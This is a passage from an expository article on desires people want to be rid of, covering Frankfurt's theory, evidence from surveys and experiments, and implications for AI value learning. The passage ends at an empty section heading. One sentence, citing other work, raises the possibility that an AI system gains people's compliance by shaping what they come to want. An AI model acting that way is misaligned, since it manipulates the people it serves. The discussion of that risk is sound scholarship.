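# Desires people want to be rid of: the empirical evidence and its use in value learning

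## What it means to want to be rid of a desire

An unwanted desire is a desire that its owner wants to be rid of. A smoker who wants a cigarette has an ordinary desire. If she also wishes she didn't want it, she has a desire about a desire, and her craving is unwanted. Philosophers have analysed such cases since the 1970s, and psychologists, behavioural economists and addiction researchers have gathered evidence on how common they are and what people do about them. Artificial intelligence researchers have taken an interest more recently, because a system that learns what people want by watching them will learn that the smoker wants cigarettes but may never learn that she wishes she didn't.

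The terms for describing desires about desires come from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire for anything other than a desire, such as a cigarette, sleep, or getting some work done. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some desire. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act that person's will. A second-order volition is a second-order desire for a particular desire to be one's will. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for their drug in order to understand them better. The doctor does not want to take the drug, and might arrange beforehand that he could not get any. He has a second-order desire to crave the drug but no second-order volition, because he does not want the craving to move him to act.

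On this account, people can want a thing without feeling anything, without knowing that they want it, or while sincerely believing that they don't. This makes it harder to measure desires by asking people about them.

### Three addicts

Frankfurt's best-known examples are three drug addicts with the same physical dependence, all of whom take the drug when the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When it loses, he can meaningfully say that the force that moved him was not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving began to fade he would try to revive it. Frankfurt calls the third man a wanton. He too may want both to take the drug and to refrain, and he may plan cleverly to get it, but he does not care which desire wins. All animals and very young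 children are wantons, and adults act wantonly some of the time. Real addicts may or may not resemble any of the three. Henden (2023), in *Addiction and autonomy*, thinks that many are probably willing.

These men differ in what they do about the craving. The unwilling addict tries everything he can think of to beat it, the willing addict would try to sustain it, and the wanton has no reason to do either. Counting doses would not reveal these differences, so anyone trying to infer second-order desires has to look at these other actions or listen to what people say.

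The definition also does not specify where a second-order volition comes from. Frankfurt allows in a footnote that it need not be a moral stance, and that a person may form one capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. He also grants that people can be torn or self-deceived about their second-order desires, as they can about first-order ones. A second-order wish to be rid of a desire may be wise or silly.

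### What an unwanted desire is not

Several more common states of mind are mistaken for unwanted desires. Suppose a woman is lying in bed at 1 a.m., watching short videos on her phone, with her alarm set for 6:30.

The woman with the phone may simply want both the videos and the sleep. This conflict between goals requires no second-order desire, so even the wanton can have it. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes two men. One chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him but grants that there is something to be said for sex, so he counts its absence as a loss. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no loss in giving them up. If the woman has only a conflict of goals, she is like the first man, and she would happily watch until two if she had the next morning free.

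Regretting an act is different from wanting to be rid of the desire behind it. A woman who stays up watching videos on her phone may regret it when the alarm goes off, perhaps because the videos were dull or because a meeting turned out to start at eight. She can be sorry about Tuesday night and still not mind wanting to watch on Wednesday. Someone else might put the phone down at eleven every night and regret nothing, yet be tired of feeling the pull to keep watching. That unwanted desire would not appear in a log of her phone use.

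Wanting to be rid of a desire is harder to distinguish from wanting to keep it but behave differently, and the notion of a second-order volition does not distinguish them. The woman may want her desire for sleep to determine what she does at eleven o'clock and still be fond of the competing desire. Dieters often want to eat less without wanting to lose their appetite, and Watson observes that people would feel something had gone out of life if hunger disappeared and they lived on tasteless capsules. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) makes a similar point that having a guilty pleasure does not imply wanting to be without it in future. In the strict sense, an unwanted desire is one that a person would remove if they could. When people restrict what they do, that alone is evidence only that they want to behave differently.

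She may also think that she ought not to be doing this, because responsible parents are asleep by now. That is a moral judgement, and she can hold it without wishing to change. Questionnaires can measure the two separately. In *On the pursuit of desired attitudes*, DeMarree, Clark and colleagues (2017) asked 112 undergraduates to rate, on nine-point scales, their actual attitude to McDonald's, the attitude they would ideally like to have and the one they felt they ought to have. The "ideal" and "ought" answers had a correlation of 0.58, so they overlapped considerably but were not the same. With their other answers held constant, students with a warmer ideal attitude thought they were more likely to eat at McDonald's in the next month, while those with a warmer "ought" attitude thought they were less likely to. The second result is fragile, because it was no longer significant when ideal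 attitudes were removed from the model, and earlier studies by the same group had found similar results for the two kinds of answer. Still, asking people only what they should want is not a reliable way to learn what they wish they wanted.

Observers can make the same confusion about someone else's desires. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self, and philosophers have usually explained this by the fact that she rejects it. In a reversed case, Sandra has an aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it to fit in with friends who use the drug. People now tend to see the aversion as part of her true self, although she rejects it. On Knobe's reading of the experimental work, people assign to the true self whatever draws a person towards the good. If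 he is right, anyone who labels other people's desires as unwanted, including a paid data labeller, is liable to record their own opinion of heroin or phones instead of whether the person wants to be rid of the desire.

Finally, she may object only to being tired, and would have no complaint if she could manage on five hours' sleep. This can be hard to distinguish from wanting to be rid of the desire, since dislike of the consequences is often why people want to lose a desire. One smoker may hate her cough but have no wish to stop enjoying cigarettes. A second may want the craving gone because cigarettes are harmful, but would gladly keep it if someone invented a harmless cigarette. Her desire is unwanted only conditionally, and the harmless cigarette would serve her as well as a cure for the craving. A third would want to be free of the craving even if cigarettes were harmless.

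Watson adds a complication for anyone who asks smokers directly whether they want to be rid of their desire to smoke. A nagging desire gives a person a reason to get rid of it, and one way to do that is to satisfy it. A smoker in the middle of a craving can relieve it with a cigarette. A desire is unwanted in the sense used here when the person wants to stop having the cravings, and smoking the next cigarette does not fulfil that wish.

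### Reflex and reflection

Most discussion of second-order preferences has taken place in philosophy and economics. Liu, a psychologist, and three colleagues have been working on an account of how first-order and second-order preferences come into conflict. They propose that first-order preferences are reflexive, meaning that people act on them without deliberating, while second-order preferences are reflective and take a person's values and beliefs into account. For example, someone whose reflex is to spend their whole paycheck may, on reflection, wish they had a taste for saving. Liu and colleagues explain this conflict using psychology's familiar distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

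Reflexes need not be bodily appetites. Liu's example is a workaholic, whose first-order preference is always to work. This preference more likely grew out of valuing hard work than out of visceral enjoyment, and has since become habit. The example shows that an unwanted desire need not be a vice. An employer would call the workaholic's desire discipline, and an observer of the kind Knobe describes might well take it to be his true self, even if he longs to rest on Sundays.

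Liu treats both the reflex and the considered view as potentially rational, so reflection does not automatically take priority. Liu proposes comparing the utility, or satisfaction, of following the reflex with that of keeping to the considered view. If the spending spree yields more satisfaction than the sense of having stuck to the plan, the person should spend. Self-control, on this account, means acting on the second-order preference despite a conflicting first-order one.

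The account has two weak points. Its comparison needs a common scale for two quite different satisfactions, and it is not obvious where one would come from. It also defines second-order preferences as reflective, which leaves no obvious place for a wish to be rid of a desire when the wish is itself a reflex, such as a flinch of shame learned in childhood. Frankfurt's looser definition allows for such wishes. Empirical work is at an early stage. Liu's dissertation, *Through the looking glass of choice*, offers initial evidence for a way of measuring these conflicts and examines how choices can mask them.

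### Learning values from choices

Masking of this kind is a problem for machines that learn from choices. Value learning means building AI systems that infer what people value from their behaviour, feedback or words. The usual reason for doing this is that programmers who try to write down human values in advance are likely to get them wrong. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the name "value learning problem" to Soares, and lists observed decisions, texts and conversations among the materials a system might learn from. Much of this work relies on the economists' idea of revealed preference, that people's choices show what they prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the standard methods of fine-tuning language models on human preferences back to this idea. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*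 (2024) describes the preference-based approach as dominant in the theory and practice of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably on human values. Part of the appeal is practical, since behaviour is data that the system can access, as *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) notes.

Suppose such a system learns from the smoker's purchases, and she buys cigarettes on 19 days out of 20. A common statistical model of choice uses the logarithm of the odds of buying to measure how much more the buyer values buying than not buying. Here the odds are 19 to 1 and the logarithm is about 2.9, well above zero, so the system infers that she values cigarettes highly and reminds her when she is running low. A willing addict with the same receipts gets the same score, and more receipts would make the estimate more precise without distinguishing the two smokers. Clicks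 have the same defect. *Recommended Selves* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from seeing a smoker light up whether he is enjoying a deserved reward or feeling ashamed of buying another pack, and that twelve seconds spent on a video may be twelve seconds of hate-watching. Besbes and Kanoria (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, showed in a theoretical model that a platform that optimises for engagement signals can significantly reduce its users' utility. To correct the system by her behaviour alone, the smoker would have to stop buying cigarettes, which she cannot manage. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a similar problem for users of recommendation feeds, who must hold back from engaging at all to steer the algorithm away from what their impulses favour.

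### The argument

Other evidence might do better than purchases. People complain about their desires, pay to keep themselves from acting on them, and seek treatment to lose them. The case for letting an AI system use such evidence has four premises:

1. People have unwanted desires and reveal them in words or acts.
2. The data separate these desires from noise, error and ordinary conflict.
3. The wish to be rid of the desire is the person's own and would survive reflection.
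4. A learning system can recover that wish without distorting it.

Conclusion: the system should give the unwanted desire less weight than its grip on behaviour would suggest.

A few clear cases would make Premise 1 true, but the argument matters in practice only if there are many.

Premise 2 is more demanding. In the McDonald's study, 69 of the 112 students reported an ideal attitude different from their actual one, and 23 of those wanted to like McDonald's more. Some of these differences may reflect a real wish to feel differently, and some may come from careless answers on a nine-point scale. Even a real difference between someone's actual and ideal attitudes is not enough to show that they have a desire they want to be rid of.

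Premise 3 makes two claims, and one can be true when the other is false. Sandra's wish to lose her aversion to heroin is hers in the sense that she has it, but it comes from her friends' habits and might not survive reflection. "Reflection" here means adequate information and thought, and what counts as adequate is disputed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that this is partly because the standards for idealising someone's preferences are themselves preferences about preferences.

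Premise 4 can fail even when the wish is real and well considered. A system might exaggerate the wish because it learned it from people who like to sound virtuous, or it might change the wish while serving it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that judging systems by whether they satisfy expressed preferences does not distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets their compliance by shaping what they come to want.

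The conclusion also rests on the assumption that the system's purpose is to serve what people would endorse on reflection. Liu's comparison of utilities gives a reason to question this, because on that view satisfying an unwanted desire is sometimes the better choice. The conclusion also doesn't specify how much less weight an unwanted desire should get, and a smoker in withdrawal has a claim to relief whatever she thinks of her craving.

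For a given desire, some of the premises may be true and others false. The first two are probably true of a smoker who has tried four times to quit and asks her doctor for something to stop the cravings. For the woman with the phone, premise 2 is the most likely to be false, since she may only want more sleep. The man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work clearly wants to be rid of them, so in his case the argument depends on premise 3.

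## What people report about their unwanted desires

Few surveys have directly asked people whether they have desires they want to be rid of. Psychologists have instead asked whether a desire conflicts with a goal, and whether people would like to feel differently about things they like or dislike. Health agencies have asked smokers whether they want to quit. These questions are close to the one premise 1 depends on, but people can answer yes to any of them without wanting to be rid of a desire.

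### A week of desires

The most detailed record of desire in everyday life comes from *Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012), in which 205 adults in Würzburg, Germany, carried a BlackBerry for a week. It signalled seven times a day, at random moments within a 14-hour window. At each signal, participants said whether they were feeling a desire or had felt one in the past half hour. If so, they picked its type from a list, rated its strength from 0 to 7 ("irresistible"), and said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it, even partly. They then rated how much it conflicted with their personal goals, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very highly), and chose the conflicting goals from a list of 20. Participants completed 92% of the questionnaires and reported 7,827 desires.

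Just over half of these desires (53%) involved no conflict, and only 9% got the highest conflict rating. People tried to resist 42% of their desires, and resisting seemed to work: they acted on about 17% of the desires they resisted and 70% of those they didn't. Strong desires were no more likely than weak ones to conflict with a goal, so a system that measured how badly someone wants something could not infer from that whether the desire troubles them.

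*What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012), a second paper on the same data, compares kinds of desire. The figures below come from Hofmann and colleagues' supplement.

| Desire | Strength (0–7) | Conflict (0–4) | Resisted | Acted on despite resisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 4.18 | 2.11 | 53% | 16% |
| Sleep | 4.54 | 1.69 | 61% | 15% |
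| Sport | 4.37 | 1.38 | 35% | 9% |
| Media | 3.65 | 1.32 | 23% | 42% |
| Tobacco | 3.54 | 1.28 | 39% | 17% |
| Alcohol | 3.40 | 0.92 | 30% | 22% |
| Eating | 4.03 | 0.84 | 44% | 22% |
| Work | 4.05 | 0.64 | 15% | 43% |

Desires for media and work were the hardest to resist, though the figure for work rests on only about 35 cases, because people didn't try to resist most of the 233 desires to work they reported. Desires for tobacco and alcohol were, surprisingly, the weakest on average, but the sample was mostly students, with an average age of 25, and few of them were probably heavily dependent on either.

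A desire can conflict with a goal without being unwanted, as the row for sleep shows. People tried to resist 61% of their desires to sleep, more than for any other kind, but a student fighting to stay awake in a seminar wants to sleep later, not to be someone who never feels sleepy. Sport also scored above average for conflict, though plenty of people wish they wanted to exercise more. Academic achievement alone made up about a fifth of the conflicting goals that participants named, so much of the conflict in these data probably comes from fitting rest and fun around coursework.

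The list of goals gives a rough way to look for desires that people wanted to lose. Of the 7,573 conflicting goals participants named, 155 (about 2%) were "ending a dependence" and another 138 were about remaining abstinent. These goals don't correspond exactly to unwanted desires, since someone who hated craving crisps might have chosen "healthy eating", and someone trying to end a dependence on cigarettes might care only about not smoking. Still, a researcher could use the same week of data to report that 47% of desires were in conflict, or that about 2% conflicted with a wish to end a dependence. Premise 1 is true on either figure, but it matters much less on the second.

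A signal in the middle of the day also reaches people before they know how things turned out. The day reconstruction method avoids this by having people divide the previous day into episodes and answer questions about each one. Delaney and Lades (2017), in *Present Bias and Everyday Self-Control Failures*, used it to collect people's reports of their own failures of self-control. These reports include people's own judgments of what they did, though hindsight can affect those judgments. For example, a bad morning may make the night before look worse than it seemed at the time. The reports also judge an act, and don't establish whether the person wants to be rid of the desire behind it.

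### Indulging without conflict

Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, tested the view that self-control partly consists in choosing the right moments to indulge a desire. If it were only the ability to resist, frequent indulgence would be some evidence that a desire was out of control. They reanalysed four datasets collected by methods like Hofmann's, with 559 people and 32,049 measurement occasions. Participants had also completed a standard 13-item questionnaire on self-control. The researchers estimated how much more readily each person acted on desires when conflict was low, and called this tendency strategic indulgence.

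People who scored higher on self-control reported weaker conflicts overall. They were no less likely than others to act on desires that conflicted with a goal, but were more likely to act on desires that didn't. On scales from 0 to 100, ten extra points of self-control went with about 2.4 extra points of indulgence when there was no conflict. People with more self-control were also happier, and weaker conflicts accounted for more of this than acting on desires that didn't conflict with a goal. Since the studies measured mood and conflict at the same moments, a good mood may equally have made conflicts seem weaker.

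The evidence for strategic indulgence is not yet strong. The researchers had already explored the idea in two of the datasets before they registered their analysis. In the other two, the link with self-control was about a third as large and not statistically significant, although those datasets had far fewer observations. *Meaning Over Pleasure* (Bernecker, Becker and Guobyte, 2025) proposes a simpler explanation, that people with high self-control just prefer meaningful activities to pleasurable ones. If so, they may have fewer conflicts because they are less tempted, rather than because they time their indulgences well.

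Both explanations are reasons not to treat indulgence as a sign that a desire is unwanted. A man who eats cake every Friday without harming anything he cares about is managing his desire well and probably likes having it. A system that gave that desire less weight because cake is an indulgence would misjudge what he wants.

The measure of conflict was also unstable across the four datasets. Average conflict, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, was 14 in one and 47 in another. The samples and response scales differed, so no single figure can be treated as the amount of conflict in everyday life.

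### Wishing to feel differently

Research on desired attitudes comes closest to measuring second-order preferences directly. Wheeler and DeMarree (2019), in *Prevalence, antecedents and consequences of actual‒desired attitude discrepancies*, present this research as a study of the capacity that Frankfurt described. In the usual questionnaire, which the McDonald's study used, people are first told that their actual, ideal and "ought" attitudes are sometimes the same and sometimes different, and then rate each one separately.

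In *Wanting other attitudes*, DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues (2014) gave this questionnaire to 105 undergraduates on ten topics, including exercise, abortion, Walmart and themselves. The ideal attitude differed from the actual one in 47% of cases. The average gap was 0.95 points on a nine-point scale, or about two points among those who had one. Across all the topics this research group has tried, Wheeler and DeMarree put the median share of people with a gap at nearly half. The share for individual topics ranged from 16% for nudity to 77% for students' attitudes to exams.

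Most of these people do not have an unwanted desire. In the ten-topic study, 72% of the gaps between actual and ideal attitudes belonged to people who wanted to be more positive. Someone who wishes she liked exercise more has a second-order desire, but she wants to gain a desire rather than lose one. Only about 13% of all the answers came from people who wanted to be less positive, and many of those answers were about politicians or the Iraq war, where the wish has little to do with craving. McDonald's is a better example of an unwanted desire, and 46 of the 112 students wanted to like it less.

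The questionnaire can also miss the clearest cases of unwanted desire, because it measures attitudes, which are evaluations of something as good or bad, and people can want things they consider bad. A smoker who despises cigarettes but craves them all day might rate smoking at the bottom of the scale and rate her ideal attitude the same. She would show no gap between her actual and ideal attitudes, although she is just like Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

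The gaps that do appear reflect more than careless answering. In the ten-topic study, people with larger gaps felt more torn about the topic, even after DeMarree and colleagues controlled for how many good and bad things people saw in it. Desired attitudes also predict what people do. In one of their experiments, students chose additives for a cup of coffee and then drank it. Students who already liked coffee asked for less sweetener and creamer, while those who wished they liked it more asked for extra, apparently to make it easier to like. Among students who felt committed to their desired attitude, those with a stronger wish to like coffee also drank more of it, though this result was only marginally significant.

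Commitment mattered in another of their studies, on the death penalty. Of 163 students, 97 reported a desired attitude that differed from their actual one, but many of the differences were as small as a third of a scale point, which a slip on one of three rating scales would produce. The desired attitude predicted which study on whether executions deter murder students found more convincing if they were highly committed to that attitude, but not if they had little commitment to it. A researcher who wants to separate real wishes from noise, as premise 2 requires, should therefore ask how much people care about changing as well as how they would like to feel.

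Some people do get the attitude they want. Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues (2023), in *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change*, had over a thousand students read an interview with a fictitious politician and then told them whether her politics matched their own. The students rated how they felt about her and how they would like to feel, and then went back over their earlier thoughts without learning anything new. In this and the team's other experiments, desired attitudes predicted the direction in which actual attitudes then changed. This supports the view that these wishes are real, but liking for a stranger is easier to change than a craving for cigarettes. University at Buffalo's *Motivated Attitude Change*, a summary from DeMarree's laboratory, notes that gaps between actual and desired attitudes often persist.

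### Smokers who want to quit

The case for premise 1 looks strongest for smoking. The most recent national estimates for the United States come from *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024), which analysed a 2022 survey of 27,651 adults. According to its abstract, as reprinted by NAQC (2024), an association of telephone quitlines, 67.7% of the country's 28.8 million adult smokers wanted to quit. In the past year, 53.3% had tried and 8.8% had succeeded, counting only those who had stayed off cigarettes for at least six months.

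That is roughly 19 million smokers who wanted to quit. The question was about smoking, so the figure doesn't count unwanted desires. Quitting would satisfy the wish even if the craving never went away. Some of these smokers surely want to be free of the craving as well. Others may love cigarettes and want to quit because of the price or a new baby. The survey could also miss people who want to be rid of the craving, such as a man who would take a pill to end it but says he doesn't want to quit because he dreads withdrawal.

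A quit attempt shows what someone wanted when they made it, which may not be what they want now, though the effort it takes makes it look like stronger evidence. In *Quit attempts and cessation support among youth smokers in Saudi Arabia*, 77% of young people who had used tobacco or nicotine in the past year said they had tried to quit in that time, while 64% of those who answered a separate question said they wanted to stop now. The two questions had different numbers of respondents, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable, but some of these young people had probably tried, failed and stopped wanting to quit. Counting attempts also misses people who want to change but have given up trying. When an attempt fails, the smoker may have given in to a craving despite a settled wish to quit, or may have decided that quitting wasn't worth it.

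The most striking figures concern regret. *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (Fong et al., 2004) found that about 90% of smokers in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States agreed that they would not start if they had their time again. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak et al., 2017) reported a figure of about 72% from a later American survey. But this regret concerns a decision made years ago, often in adolescence. A woman of 60 may wish she had never started smoking and still prefer to keep the pleasure she gets from it than spend a miserable year quitting. A system that inferred from her sincere regret that she wants help to quit now would be wrong.

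The evidence so far establishes premise 1 for smoking only in the weak sense that many smokers must have unwanted cravings. The surveys don't show how many, because none of these questions distinguishes wanting to be rid of the craving from wanting to stop smoking.

### Whose standard

Participants in Hofmann's study judged for themselves whether a desire conflicted with their goals, but researchers often make that judgement for people. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2020), in *Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure*, object that much consumer research treats choosing a pleasure as a failure of self-control. In a typical experiment, participants choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad, and researchers count choosing the cake as a failure. But someone who chooses the cake may have no goal that a slice would harm, or may have eaten lightly all day to have it. Vosgerau and colleagues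 argue that a choice is a failure of self-control only if it violates a long-term goal the person holds and the person expects to regret it.

Data from Hofmann's team support this objection. The team asked 69 outsiders to rate how problematic each kind of desire would be for the average person. Women in the main study reported slightly more conflict than men, but the outsiders' ratings implied that women's desires were less problematic. People with a strong sense of entitlement reported less conflict than others, but by the outsiders' ratings their desires were, if anything, more problematic. Perfectionists reported more conflict. So the amount of conflict people feel depends partly on their own standards, and ranking these groups by someone else's standards would give a different order.

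Expected regret is a better test of failure than cake, but it too concerns the act. To find unwanted desires, a survey would have to ask about the desire itself, perhaps like this:

1. Do you find yourself wanting this, whether or not you think it is good?
2. If you could stop wanting it, with no effort or side effects, would you?
3. Would you still choose that if acting on the desire did you no harm?
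4. Is this how you would like to be, or only how you think you should be?
5. How much do you care about changing it?

The second question is essential, and none of the surveys above includes it. It distinguishes smokers who want their craving gone from those who want to keep the craving and overcome it. The third identifies people who would be just as satisfied with a harmless cigarette as with losing the craving. Researchers would also need to repeat the questions on different days, both when the craving is strong and when it is absent. A wish that people report only the morning after giving in deserves less confidence than one they report every time.

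### Wording and social desirability

Even with good questions, small changes in wording or order can change the answers. In Hofmann's study, participants said whether they had resisted a desire before they rated how much it conflicted with their goals. Someone who had just reported resisting may have felt obliged to find a reason. Smoking surveys differ more obviously in what they ask. CDC's *At a glance* reports that 65.3% of American school students who used tobacco in 2021 were "seriously thinking about quitting", which is different from wanting to quit and could be more or less common. *Mapping indicators of tobacco and related product use* found that the Eurobarometer, a regular survey across the European Union, changed its questions on quit attempts in 2012 and dropped them in 2023. Any trend across those surveys would therefore partly reflect changes in the questions.

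Measurements of desired attitudes depend on how the questions are worded, which matters for value learning. DeMarree and colleagues asked the same 105 students about their attitudes in two ways. One used the usual separate scales. The other asked for a single attitude rating first, and only then whether the student would like a different attitude and by how much. The two methods did not agree well. The single rating reflected students' ideal attitudes as well as their actual ones. A plain rating of how much someone likes a thing may therefore mix what they like with what they wish they liked, and a system that later corrected the rating for the wish would count the wish twice. Which method is better remains unsettled. The gaps from the two-step method failed to predict which articles the students wanted to read, but Wheeler and DeMarree mention preliminary results in which that method predicted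 outcomes better than the separate scales.

People may also report the wishes that make them look good. When DeMarree and colleagues asked 133 Stanford students about exercise, half wanted a different attitude, and 65 of those 67 wanted to like it more. Exercise is good for people, so the students may have been sincere, but they may also have been trying to look good. The coffee study offers some reassurance, because students acted on their wish when they had little to gain by it. But coffee carries no stigma. A smoker talking to a health agency, or a parent answering questions about screen time, has more reason to give the respectable answer, and the coffee study doesn't show whether that answer is sincere.

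People who give a socially approved answer may be sincere, because other people's approval can create a real wish. In another experiment by DeMarree and colleagues, 90 American adults gave their opinion on a junk food tax and then received made-up feedback. Some were told that people who shared their opinion tended to have admirable qualities, and others were told this about people who disagreed with them. Wheeler and DeMarree report that the feedback widened the gap between actual and desired attitudes, and that people with a wider gap felt more conflicted. If one paragraph praising strangers can have this effect, an app that asks "Would you like to be someone who spends less time here?" may create some of the wishes it records.

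## Preferences that reverse with time or with the question

Surveys depend on what people are willing to say about themselves. Experimenters can avoid this by having people make the same decision twice and comparing the answers. The answers often differ, which researchers call a preference reversal. The term covers two findings. In one, people plan to eat fruit next week but take the chocolate when the time comes. In the other, people choose one bet over another and then, minutes later, put a higher price on the bet they turned down.

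Reversals over time appear to support premise 2, because the person seems to have both a settled plan and a desire that disrupts it. Reversals between questions involve no temptation, but they raise doubts about how anyone could measure a preference.

### How discounting can undo a plan

Economists explain reversals over time by discounting, which means giving a benefit less weight the longer one has to wait for it. In the standard model, which is exponential, a benefit *u* that arrives in *t* days is worth δ^t × *u* today, where δ is at most 1. If δ is 0.99, an extra day's wait always reduces the value by 1%, whether that day is tomorrow or a year away. Two options a day apart therefore keep the same ranking as they get closer, and someone who discounts exponentially sticks to her plans unless she learns something new or her tastes change.

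Many people don't seem to discount like this. *Time consistency and stationarity* discusses someone who would rather have $100 now than $105 tomorrow, but would rather have $105 in eleven days than $100 in ten. Hyperbolic discounting fits this pattern by making a benefit *u* that arrives in *t* days worth *u* / (1 + *kt*) today, where a higher *k* means more impatience. If *k* is 0.06, $105 tomorrow is worth about $99 now, so she takes the $100. But $100 in ten days is worth $62.50 now and $105 in eleven days is worth about $63.25, so she prefers to wait. She gives both answers on the same day, so they predict a change of plan only if her preferences stay the same until day ten.

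Most recent work uses a simpler formula, quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

u₀ is what she gets now, u₁ is what she gets tomorrow, and so on. β represents present bias, which reduces the weight of everything she gets later by the same factor.

Suppose a workout causes 6 units of discomfort on the day and brings 10 units of benefit the day after, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. On Monday, a woman thinks about exercising on Tuesday. The discomfort and the benefit are both in the future, so β halves them. The workout is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, and she plans to go. On Tuesday the discomfort is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit still counts for half. The workout is now worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, and she stays at home. She has learned nothing new since Monday, so her preferences are time-inconsistent.

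If she is naive, she doesn't know this. On Monday she expects to go on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she expects to go on Wednesday. If she is sophisticated, she correctly predicts on Monday that she will stay at home. People can also be in between. She will go only if 10β is at least 6, so someone whose β is 0.5 but who believes it is 0.6 or more will wrongly expect to go. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020) cites a laboratory study in which people seemed to understand less than a quarter of their own self-control problems.

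We can't rely on naive people to report all their unwanted desires, because a naive person won't complain on Monday about a reluctance she doesn't expect to feel on Tuesday. A sophisticated person might not complain either. The formulas describe how much weight she gives to the present but don't show whether she minds, and she might foresee a lazy Tuesday and look forward to it.

### Food chosen in advance

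In the best-known test, Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam and asked which one they would like in a week's time. The options were healthy (apples and bananas) or unhealthy (chocolate bars, crisps and nuts). A week later the researchers came back and told people they could have any snack they wanted, without mentioning the earlier choice. Participants didn't know they were in an experiment. They made each choice either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most of them would be hungry, which gave four groups of 50. The last two columns below give percentages of the people who had planned on that type of snack.

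| When planning | When eating | Planned on fruit | Switched from fruit | Switched to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% | 5% |
| Not hungry | Hungry | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 56% | 69% | 0% |
| Not hungry | Not hungry | 74% | 62% | 8% |

Overall, about 100 of the 200 participants planned on fruit, and roughly 70 of those switched to an unhealthy snack. Only about five of the others switched to fruit. Failing to foresee their hunger can't explain all of this, because people who were equally hungry both times also switched. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers know exactly how strong the desire is because they are feeling it, but they put off resisting it until later.

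People's advance choices also depended on how hungry they were when they made them. Among people choosing a snack to eat after lunch the following week, 44% of those who were hungry picked something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten. A system that treated the advance choice as someone's considered view would partly be measuring how hungry they were when they chose.

Sadoff and colleagues ran a larger test with 389 shoppers in low-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. Each shopper filled a $10 basket from a list of 20 foods, half of them fruit and vegetables and half sweets or salty snacks, for delivery a week later. At the door, the delivery person unexpectedly offered to swap up to four items. Across the deliveries for which shoppers could not rule out swaps beforehand, 46% of shoppers made at least one. The average basket lost about 0.19 items of fruit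 and vegetables.

In Chicago, all of the fruit and vegetables were perishable and none of the snacks were, so a shopper who swapped a peach for crisps might just have been avoiding bruised fruit. In Los Angeles the researchers therefore offered mostly perishable snacks, such as bakery goods, and still found a similar shift.

Many of the swaps don't look like temptation, though. Of the 203 baskets that shoppers changed, only 96, or just under half, moved towards snacks. Another 91 kept the same balance between produce and snacks, as would happen if someone swapped one kind of crisps for another, and 16 ended up with a higher share of produce. Shoppers who had made swaps were less likely to accept a later offer to fix their orders in advance, which may mean that they were naive or that they liked being able to swap.

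Similar shifts appear when the delay is only a few hours. In *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating?*, VanEpps, Downs and Loewenstein (2016) found that office workers who had to order lunch in the morning chose meals with about 5% fewer calories than those who ordered at lunchtime, a marginally significant difference. In a second experiment, at a university, people who ordered before a morning class chose about 10% fewer calories than those who ordered after it. Hunger accounted for part of that difference. VanEpps and colleagues also consider the possibility that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, so that they focus on health when ordering early and on taste when ordering late. If so, people who order early are attending to different features of the meal, and may not be thinking more carefully than those who order later.

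The most detailed study of real meals found no overall shift. Danzer and Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, had 73 students at a Bavarian college order lunch from their canteen's full menu, both for the same day and for a week later. They asked the students not to eat for two hours before each session, so hunger probably varied less than in Amsterdam. The students knew they would choose again the next week, and a random draw decided which of their orders they got.

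Whole meals were about as healthy whether students ordered them a week ahead or on the day. But when students ordered on the day, the average share of fruit and vegetables was lower in main dishes (34%, down from 39%) and higher in desserts (37%, up from 26%). Danzer and Zeidler suggest that students kept a mental budget for how healthy lunch should be, and made up for a burger with an apple. Anyone who looked only at the main dishes would conclude that the students had given in to temptation.

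Their result is weaker evidence against time inconsistency than 3,666 observations would normally provide, because each observation records whether a student picked a particular menu item. A student who ordered three items from a menu of 25 contributed 25 observations. The estimated shift for whole meals was close to zero (−0.03 on the statistical model's scale), with a margin of error of about 0.25 in either direction. This rules out a shift as large as the one for main dishes (−0.89), but not a modest one. The participants also differed from those in the other studies, and Bavarian students ordering a full lunch may be less tempted than office workers offered a free Mars bar.

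### Effort and money

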